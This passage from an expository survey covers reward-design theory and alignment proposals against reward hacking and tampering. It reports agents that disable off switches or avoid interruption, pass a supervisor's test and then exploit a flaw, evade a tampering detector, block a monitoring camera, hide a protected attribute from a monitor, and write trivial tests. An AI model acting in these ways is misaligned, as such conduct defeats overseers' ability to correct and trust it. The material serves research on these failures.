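Finally, the designer can merge states that behave identically, meaning that every action earns the same average reward in each and leads to each merged group of states with the same probability. For example, a delivery robot's state might record the colour of a parcel, which affects nothing. Solving the merged task's Bellman equation gives a value for each group. Assigning that value to every state in the group also solves the original equation, which has only one solution, so the same actions are optimal in both tasks. If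 red parcels had to go to a different door, the colour would matter, and a robot that couldn't see it would have a partially observable task.

### Rewards that are equivalent only in training

Designers often train an agent in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from those of the real world. A reward that is equivalent to the intended one under the simulator's dynamics may not be equivalent in the real world.

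Potential-based shaping preserves the intended objective under any change in what actions do, because its extra rewards cancel within each run, however likely that run is. The best policy may change with the dynamics, but shaping doesn't affect which policy is best. S′-redistribution may not preserve the objective, as the delivery robot's icy road showed, because the average it keeps fixed depends on the dynamics.

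Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that S′-redistribution can keep a reward equivalent to the original under the training dynamics while making its average equal any chosen number under new dynamics. This holds for any original reward and any two sets of dynamics, and the number can be chosen separately for each state and action where the dynamics differ. The proof needs only two linear equations for each state and action, one fixing the average under the old probabilities and the other fixing it under the new ones. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

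The delivery robot, which ends up in the ditch on 20 per cent of attempts in training and 40 per cent on the icy road, shows how this works with two outcomes. If x is the reward at the door and y the reward in the ditch, the equations are

0.8x + 0.2y = 4 and 0.6x + 0.4y = L,

where L is any target. The solution is x = 8 − L and y = 4L − 12. Waiting at the depot forever is still worth 10.

| Reward at the door | Reward in the ditch | Average in training | Average on the icy road | Value of always attempting on the icy road | Best policy there |
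|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 15.8 | Attempt |
| 0 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 42.1 | Attempt |
| 8 | −12 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Wait |

The last reward looks reasonable because it credits deliveries and penalises accidents. Training on the dry road would never reveal that it differs from the original reward, but on the icy road it keeps the robot at the depot.

Skalse and Abate later showed that even a tiny difference in dynamics in a single state removes the guarantee. If the evidence about a reward can't distinguish S′-redistributions, some pairs of rewards that fit it are as far apart as possible in STARC distance under the new dynamics. They proved a similar result for a change in the discount factor, provided that the agent's actions affect where it goes. Shaping designed for a discount factor γ₁ leaves a remainder of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) at each step when the agent discounts with γ₂.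 Even if the two factors are almost equal, a large enough potential can make this remainder outweigh the task's own rewards.

These results allow rewards of any size. Suppose the new road is only slightly worse, with a 21 per cent chance of ending in the ditch instead of 20 per cent. To bring the average reward for an attempt down to 0, the designer would need a reward of 84 at the door and −316 in the ditch. If all rewards lie between −20 and 20, a shift of one percentage point can change the average by at most 0.4. Known limits on the size of rewards therefore give some protection when the dynamics change only slightly.

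Using rewards that depend only on the state and action rules out S′-redistribution but doesn't solve the whole problem. Two such rewards can still differ by a shaping term averaged over the training dynamics. With a potential of 10 at the door and 0 elsewhere, this term adds 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 for each attempt and subtracts 10 when the robot leaves the door. These cancel on average in training. On the icy road, the robot reaches the door less often, so it gains a net 1.8 per attempt.

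### Interrupting an agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions

A person supervising a learning robot may have to take over its controls. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of its task, it has more reason to stay inside, although the designer wanted it to fetch boxes. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which studies the problem for several agents learning together, notes that installing a kill switch is easy compared with training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch's use.

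Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy. The designer specifies when to interrupt the agent and which policy it must then follow. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy comes to act as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

Q-learning has this property because its updates use the highest Q-value in the next state, regardless of which action the agent takes there. A forced action therefore changes which experiences the agent has but not the values it learns from them. However, the agent needs to try every action in every state infinitely often, which it couldn't do if a supervisor always overrode it in some state. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the interruption take effect with a probability that rises towards 1, for example 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. On the hundredth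 visit, the agent would still have a one in ten chance of ignoring the interruption. If it also explores with probability 1/√n, the chance that it explores without being interrupted is 1/n. Over all visits, these chances add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the agent keeps exploring indefinitely.

Standard Sarsa instead updates its estimates with the next action the agent actually takes, including forced ones. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, γ is 0.5 and the agent starts in a state where it can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move on for a reward of 1. In the next state it can earn 1 again, but a supervisor may force it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving on is worth 2 and staying forever is worth 1.8. If the supervisor intervenes at least half the time, moving on is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay where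 nobody can interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's own policy instead of using the forced one.

Their proofs for Q-learning and the corrected Sarsa assume that the reward is correct and that the task is finite, with every state reachable from every other. The proofs cover only the limit of infinite training.

### Which algorithms adapt to overridden actions

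*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions, such as a safety filter or a damaged motor. Its modified-action MDP adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

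They proved that Q-learning, if it converges, learns the best policy for the unmodified task. So does "virtual" Sarsa, which samples the next action from the agent's own policy, as Orseau and Armstrong's corrected version does. "Empirical" Sarsa, which instead uses the executed action, accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, and in some tasks it has no stable solution. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with high returns, adapt fully to overrides.

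Langlois and Everitt tested all four on a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses between working in a simulation and working in reality, but one time in ten it ends up in the other place. In the simulation, doing the job properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw earns 1. In reality, the same behaviors earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor tests its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, for a reward of −3. The last column of the table follows from these rules.

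| Algorithm | Chosen workplace | Behaviour in simulation | Intended behaviour in reality | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Do the job | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that did the job properly in both places would average 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by passing the supervisor's test and then exploiting the flaw where it mattered. Langlois and Everitt write that the agents with the lowest reward are arguably preferable here, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

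Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable. In one grid world, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

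A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action the training program records. Q-learning ignores the override if the program records the executed action. If the program instead records the action the agent selected, Q-learning treats the override as part of the dynamics and learns to avoid it. This works only if the override depends on the agent's choice in the current state and not on the rest of its policy.

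### Rearranging the surroundings

Sometimes the reward omits something that people care about, such as the wet floor. A designer who can't retrain the agent may be able to change its surroundings so that the omission does less harm. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, give the example of a robot that pushes a box across a rug and dirties it, because the rug isn't in its model of the task. They call their method environment shaping, although it adds no rewards. It works as follows:

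1. The agent finds its best policy and gives the designer some sample runs.
2. The designer estimates the penalty for side effects. If it is above a chosen tolerance, they pick the change to the environment with the largest reduction in penalty minus its cost.
3. The agent finds its best policy in the changed environment. If its return is lower than in the original environment by more than an agreed slack, the designer undoes the change.
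4. The designer tries other changes until the side effects are tolerable or no remaining change is worth its cost.

The method bounds the agent's loss by rejecting any change that exceeds the slack. The bound requires the agent to solve its task exactly or with a known error. If the designer measures side effects correctly, they can't end up worse than at the start, but they may remain above the tolerance if no available change is good enough.

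Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proved that a change doesn't affect the agent's policy if it alters only features the policy doesn't depend on and the agent breaks ties in a fixed way. Covering the rug with a protective sheet is one such change. It also prevents the damage whichever route the robot takes, whereas moving the rug off the robot's current path protects it only while the robot keeps to that path.

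They tested the method on a simulated 15-by-15 floor with 24 possible changes and a slack of zero. After seeing at most five sample runs, the designer found a change that avoided the side effects without altering the policy, even when every route crossed the rug. Telling the robot which actions were bad helped only if the robot generalised to new situations. Otherwise, it often replaced a bad action with an equally harmful one. In a driving task with potholes, increasing the slack was the most effective way to reduce side effects. For example, lower speed limits protect passengers but make journeys longer.

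The method depends on someone noticing the side effect and being willing to act. In surveys with 180 valid responses each, 74 per cent of participants said they would lay a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5 per cent said they would install a pothole sensor in a self-driving car. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein intend the method only for side effects that aren't critical to safety.

### Choosing the training tasks

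The designer can also keep every task as it is and change how often the agent trains on each one. If the agent can tell which task it faces, and every task keeps a positive probability, this doesn't change the optimal policies, because an optimal policy has to be optimal in each task, however rare. The frequencies still matter because training usually stops short of the optimum, and mistakes on rare tasks hardly lower the average return.

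Those mistakes can include pursuing the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse that is rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead, even though the reward is correct. If it then runs skilfully to the corner of a new maze and ignores cheese elsewhere, its goal has misgeneralised. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but acts as if it had a different goal.

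The paper calls each version of the environment a level. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than an amount C under the true goal. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and β of deployment, all other levels are non-distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1.

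Ordinary training maximises the average return over the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if α is at most ε, some policy within ε of the best training return pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC there. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average training loss is at most α. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes, a policy that ignores it loses at most 0.01 on average in training. The same policy can lose close to 1 in deployment if the cheese is always away from the corner there.

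Minimax regret training instead minimizes a policy's regret on the worst possible mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best return in deployment. Since the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level and has zero regret on every mix. The minimum is therefore zero, so a policy within ε of it has regret of at most ε on any mix, including the one in deployment.

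The theorem requires that the designer can train on the relevant levels and has a correct reward there. It also assumes a program that can find the mix of levels with the highest regret, although the guarantee weakens only gradually if the program falls short. Selecting levels by low return wouldn't work as well. If the cheese is walled in, every policy gets a return of 0, so the program could keep choosing that maze even though the agent has nothing to learn from it. Selecting by high regret would avoid this, because the regret in that maze is also 0.

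Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary random training with two ways of selecting high-regret levels. PLR⊥ replays levels where the agent has done badly, and ACCEL also makes small edits to them. In the maze with cheese in the corner, random training misgeneralised until about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1 per cent. ACCEL was robust in all three test environments with only one distinguishing level in 100,000, but only when it could calculate each level's best possible return exactly.

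In practice, the program has to estimate that return, for instance from the agent's best result so far on the level. This failed in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that kept collecting keys there would waste time. With so few chests, the agent seldom did well on those levels by chance, so the program underestimated its regret. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random training. When training contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL could still prevent misgeneralisation, but only if its edits could create them.

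## Alignment proposals that change the feedback

Most of the results so far assume that the agent receives exactly the reward the designer chose. A capable agent might interfere with the sensor, program or person that produces its rewards, which researchers call reward tampering. Several alignment proposals try to prevent this, or limit the harm from rewards that are simply wrong. They change where the feedback comes from, how many future steps count in training, or what instructions the agent gets while it learns.

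### Rewards that pass through a faulty channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. They model such cases as a corrupt-reward MDP. This is an MDP with a true reward for each state s and a corruption function C_s that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

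observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s).

In the shower, the corruption function C_s turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1. In a state without corruption, it changes nothing. The designer judges the agent by its true reward, but the agent sees only the observed one. This is harder than learning from noisy rewards, because averaging many readings in the shower still gives 1 and doesn't reveal the true reward.

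If rewards can be corrupted in any way at all, no agent can do well in every case. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 for each step in the shower and 0.8 for each step of baking cakes. In one possible world, the true reward is 0 for the shower and 0.8 for baking. In another, every true reward is 1 minus its value in the first world, so the shower is worth 1 and baking 0.2. A different corruption function in the second world produces the same observations. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. The table shows its regret over 100 steps.

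| Policy | Regret in the original world | Regret in the mirror-image world |
|---|---|---|
| Always bake | 0 | 80 |
| Always stand in the shower | 80 | 0 |
| Half of each | 40 | 40 |

The two regrets add up to 80 for every policy, so one of them is at least 40. Everitt and colleagues used this argument to prove that if all true rewards and all corruption functions are possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

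Knowing that few states are corrupt isn't enough either. In one constructed set of tasks, there are n risky states, and at most two of them are corrupt. The agent can reach any state, and at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more. Even an agent that uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true rewards can lose 1 − 1/n reward per step in the long run, which is 0.9 if there are ten risky states. After exploring, it settles on the state that seems best, but its observations are also consistent with that state being the worst.

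The agent needs a way to learn about the shower while it is somewhere else. In what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, the agent in each state observes a reward for a randomly chosen state, which may not be the one it is in. For instance, a person might evaluate a description of the robot in the shower while the robot is in the laboratory.

Suppose states A and B each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent observes there. If the agent observes "A is worth 0 and B is worth 1" from both states, this must be true, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. An ordinary agent observes each state's reward only in that state. If it sees 0 in A and 1 in B, it can rule out only that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.

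More generally, suppose at most q states are corrupt and the agent can reach every state. The agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. For example, if q = 2 and the agent observes a reward from five states, at least three of the observations are correct, so the majority is right. Everitt and colleagues also proved that, under the same conditions, the average regret per step of a suitable Bayesian agent falls to zero.

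The limit on corrupt states is plausible for sensor faults, which depend on where the agent is. It is less plausible for a biased evaluator, who may make the same mistake about the shower wherever the robot is. A majority vote among reports that share an error doesn't correct it.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) applies this idea to single actions. A supervisor scores an action for its desirability, including its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval in each state, as if γ were 0. To decouple the feedback, the program draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, the supervisor scores the other, and the agent learns only from that score.

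Suppose doing the task deserves an approval of 1, while pressing a certain button deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. An agent that gets feedback on the action it takes observes 1 for the task and 10 for the button, so it learns to press the button. With decoupling, an agent that presses the button half the time observes an average of 6 for queries about the task and 5 for queries about the button. Pressing the button raises both averages by 5, so the task still scores 1 higher.

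The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whatever action the supervisor was asked about. The algorithm changes the probability of the queried action in proportion to its score. An amount that doesn't depend on the query has no effect on average, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Uesato and colleagues used this to prove that the expected update is the same as it would be without tampering. For a version of Q-learning, they proved that the differences between the learned values converge to the true differences in approval. This version must correct for querying some actions more often than others, or it can converge to tampering.

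These results preserve the supervisor's approval, which leads to the best return only if the supervisor knows the task well enough to judge every action correctly. The assumption about tampering also fails if an action raises the scores of queries about itself, for example when an agent persuades its supervisor that persuasion is good. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings.

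The experiments used a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. The table shows how often the trained agents tampered and how much true reward they earned.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
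| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had no reason to tamper, so its 6 per cent is roughly the rate of accidental bumps. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Agents trained on approval of their own actions didn't seek out the blocks but tampered when they came across them on the way to the apples. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the supervisor is wrong.

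The penalty failed even though the detector had caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent. An agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

Agents that plan ahead may also have a reason to rewrite their own reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designer wants only diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function rewards rocks instead. The user corrects the function if the robot passes by. The robot can also step on floor tiles that switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1.

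An ordinary agent judges a plan by the rewards it will receive under whatever reward function is in force at the time. The proposed alternative is for the agent to judge all future states by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later. Such an agent's behavior depends on how it predicts its own future actions.

| How the robot plans | Its best plan |
|---|---|
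| By the rewards it will receive | Set both rewards to +1, then collect rocks and diamonds |
| By its current function, expecting to act on any new one later | Avoid the user and the tiles, and collect rocks |
| By its current function, ignoring the effect of any change on its later actions | Neither avoid the user nor use the tiles, and collect diamonds once corrected |

The middle robot protects its reward function, because a correction would lead it to stop collecting rocks. The last robot has no reason to influence the function. Everitt and colleagues derive this from a causal diagram, under two assumptions. The first is that the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world. This fails if, for example, other people can inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The second is that rewards depend on the state of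 the world and not on the reward function itself.

This proposal removes a reason to tamper, but it doesn't make the reward function correct. The robot collects diamonds because it happens to pass the user, and it would have no reason to look for the user if they stood elsewhere.

Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed intended reward. A robot designed this way would go to the user as soon as possible. Under similar assumptions, its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative, though it might do this by forcefully interrogating the user. It also needs an accurate model of how the feedback relates to the intended reward, or it may dismiss a valid correction.

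### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Some forms of reward hacking take several steps, with early steps that earn nothing by themselves but make a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove the incentive for such plans. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training reinforces an action for all the rewards that follow it. MONA reinforces it only for

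immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer may be a person, a program or another model, but must not use the actual outcome.

MONA changes the optimal policy on purpose. Suppose one action leads to a later reward of 10 that the overseer doesn't foresee, and another leads to a reward of 6 that they do. Ordinary training favours the first action and MONA favours the second. This helps if the agent would get the 10 by blocking a monitoring camera, but it also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't foresee. For example, MONA would probably not have taught the Go program AlphaGo to play "Move 37", which Farquhar and colleagues cite as a move that looked like a blunder to top players but proved to be excellent.

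MONA resembles shaping with V* as the potential, which let the six-square robot act optimally by looking only at its next reward. But in shaping, a bad potential doesn't change which behavior is optimal, because the agent later loses whatever it gained from the potential. A MONA agent doesn't take later steps into account, so no later loss cancels the overseer's mistakes. The overseer therefore has to judge the long-term consequences that the agent would otherwise learn about through training.

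Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it takes an action, while an ordinary agent does. The MONA agent can still gain from deceptive inflation within a single step, by making that step look better than it is. It may also learn any other hack that earns reward immediately.

They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards at each step:

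- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then a solution. A grader checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough, and the solution's reward depends on passing them. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. The MONA model had a lower measured reward and wrote better code.
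- **Loan applications.** A model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text alone. In the training data, the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide it in the tone, for instance by describing the same finances more critically for an English teacher than for a Welsh one. Changing the stated nationality greatly reduced this model's score but didn't affect the MONA model's, which was about the best possible without using nationality.
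- **A camera and two boxes.** An agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one, as intended. When the approval was noisy, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but there was often still a planning horizon that avoided the hack.

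A variant of the loan task showed that the ban on using outcomes matters. In this variant, a frozen model made the decision, and the approval came from scoring the result. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it.

These results come from small environments designed to encourage reward hacking, and the language-model episodes had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They developed it for agents whose plans people can't evaluate, but a competent approver will be hardest to find for those agents.

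### Repairing graders and training tasks

Developers who notice that a task rewards the wrong behaviour can also fix its grader or drop the task. For example, if a model passes a programming task by hard-coding the answer to the one visible test, they can add hidden tests. The repaired grader defines a new reward, so the invariance theorems don't cover the change. The new reward may be closer to the intended one and still be hackable.

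The benchmark *Steering RL Training* shows why repairing a loophole is a natural first choice. It compares methods for preventing reward hacking on a task with a loophole, with ordinary training on the same task without the loophole as the baseline.

Developers can repair a flaw only if someone notices it. If they instead add a detector to the reward, the agent may learn to evade it, as the apple-collecting agent did. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a trained agent, although this fails if the agent has already learned to avoid detection. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

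### Telling the model that exploiting the grader is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks with flawed graders also behaved in misaligned ways on unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy leaves the flawed graders in place and changes the model's instructions.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a request for the unwanted behaviour, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", to every training prompt and remove it after training. The idea is that if the model produces the behaviour because the prompt asks for it, training is less likely to make that behaviour the default.

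No invariance theorem supports training with the request in the prompt. In MDP terms, the prompt is part of the state, so this training never visits the states the model will encounter in use, where the request is absent. Policies that behave very differently in those states can all be optimal in training. Whether the method works therefore depends on how the network generalises to prompts without the request.

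Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompting by training models to imitate flawed examples, not by reinforcement learning. In one test, every training solution was a hard-coded hack, yet with two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct solutions more often after training than before. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked much worse. The method also reduced toxic replies, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers to maths problems.

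A prompt's wording can matter a great deal. In the maths test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to protect better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, none of the prompts drew out any hacking, so this test couldn't help choose one. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often fail to elicit the trait they target, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a villainous adviser.

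Work from 2026 extends the evidence to reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two language models could pass an arithmetic task by tampering with its test. With an inoculation prompt, both exploited this loophole nearly 100 per cent of the time during training, but almost never after the prompt was removed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that MacDiarmid and colleagues used the technique in production training, and that Anthropic's risk reports describe its use for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. But it also cites Wong and colleagues (2026), who found that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

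Prompts may also still elicit the unwanted behaviour after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with a prompt that described them as malicious and evil. The models rarely misbehaved by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back. Prompts about writing code also did so to some extent, even one that described the model as writing secure code. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave on request.

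Two related methods change what a model associates with its rewards. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) finds that training a model on synthetic documents does not inoculate it against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples with the kind of evaluation they received, so that the model might generalise to stricter evaluation later. Its two experiments are small proofs of concept.

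### Does a trained network pursue its reward?

All the theorems in this section concern incentives, and a common objection is that incentives don't determine which goals a trained network learns. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In deep reinforcement learning, reward changes the network's parameters, which strengthens whatever computations led to it. The network need not come to represent the reward or seek it. Even when tampering is optimal, the network may never do it, because it never tampered during training and so the behaviour was never reinforced. The network may also pursue a goal that its training did not reward, as in goal misgeneralisation.

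Several of the experiments support this. Inoculation prompting changes a model's later behaviour while the training responses stay the same. In one run of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still didn't mention nationality and continued to hide it in the tone, probably because it was disinclined to mention it before training. They also say that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't carry them out.

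Despite this objection, the theorems establish which behaviour training rewards. In the coding task, both methods produced models that tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. Similarly, one could predict that the apple-collecting agent would tamper without assuming that it wanted reward, because it only had to discover that moving the blocks raised its score. The theorem about decoupled policy gradients also avoids part of the objection, because it describes the average update to the agent at each step rather than the optimal policy at the end.

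This reply holds for behaviour that the agent tries in training, but not for situations that training never included or habits that a language model had already acquired. The theorems therefore remain relevant despite the objection, but a designer can't predict from them alone what a network will do after deployment. Removing the reward for tampering is still worthwhile, because otherwise each successful attempt makes the next one more likely.

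The table sorts the proposals by their effect on the objective. "Preserves" means there is a proof that the agent learns or optimises the named objective despite corrupted feedback.

| Proposal | Effect on the objective | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback about states | Preserves the true reward | Few corrupt states, and a safe observation point or more than 2q observation points for each state |
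| Decoupled approval | Preserves the supervisor's approval | Tampering shifts all scores equally, and the supervisor judges long-term effects correctly |
| Planning by the current reward function | Replaces future reward functions with the current one | The function doesn't affect the world directly, and someone corrects its mistakes |
| MONA | Replaces long-term return with immediate reward plus approval | A competent approver who doesn't use outcomes |
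| Grader and task repair | Replaces a flawed reward with a better one | Someone finds the flaws |
| Inoculation prompting | Evidence but no theorem | How the network generalises when the prompt is gone |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | Early evidence but no theorem | How the network generalises to stricter evaluation |
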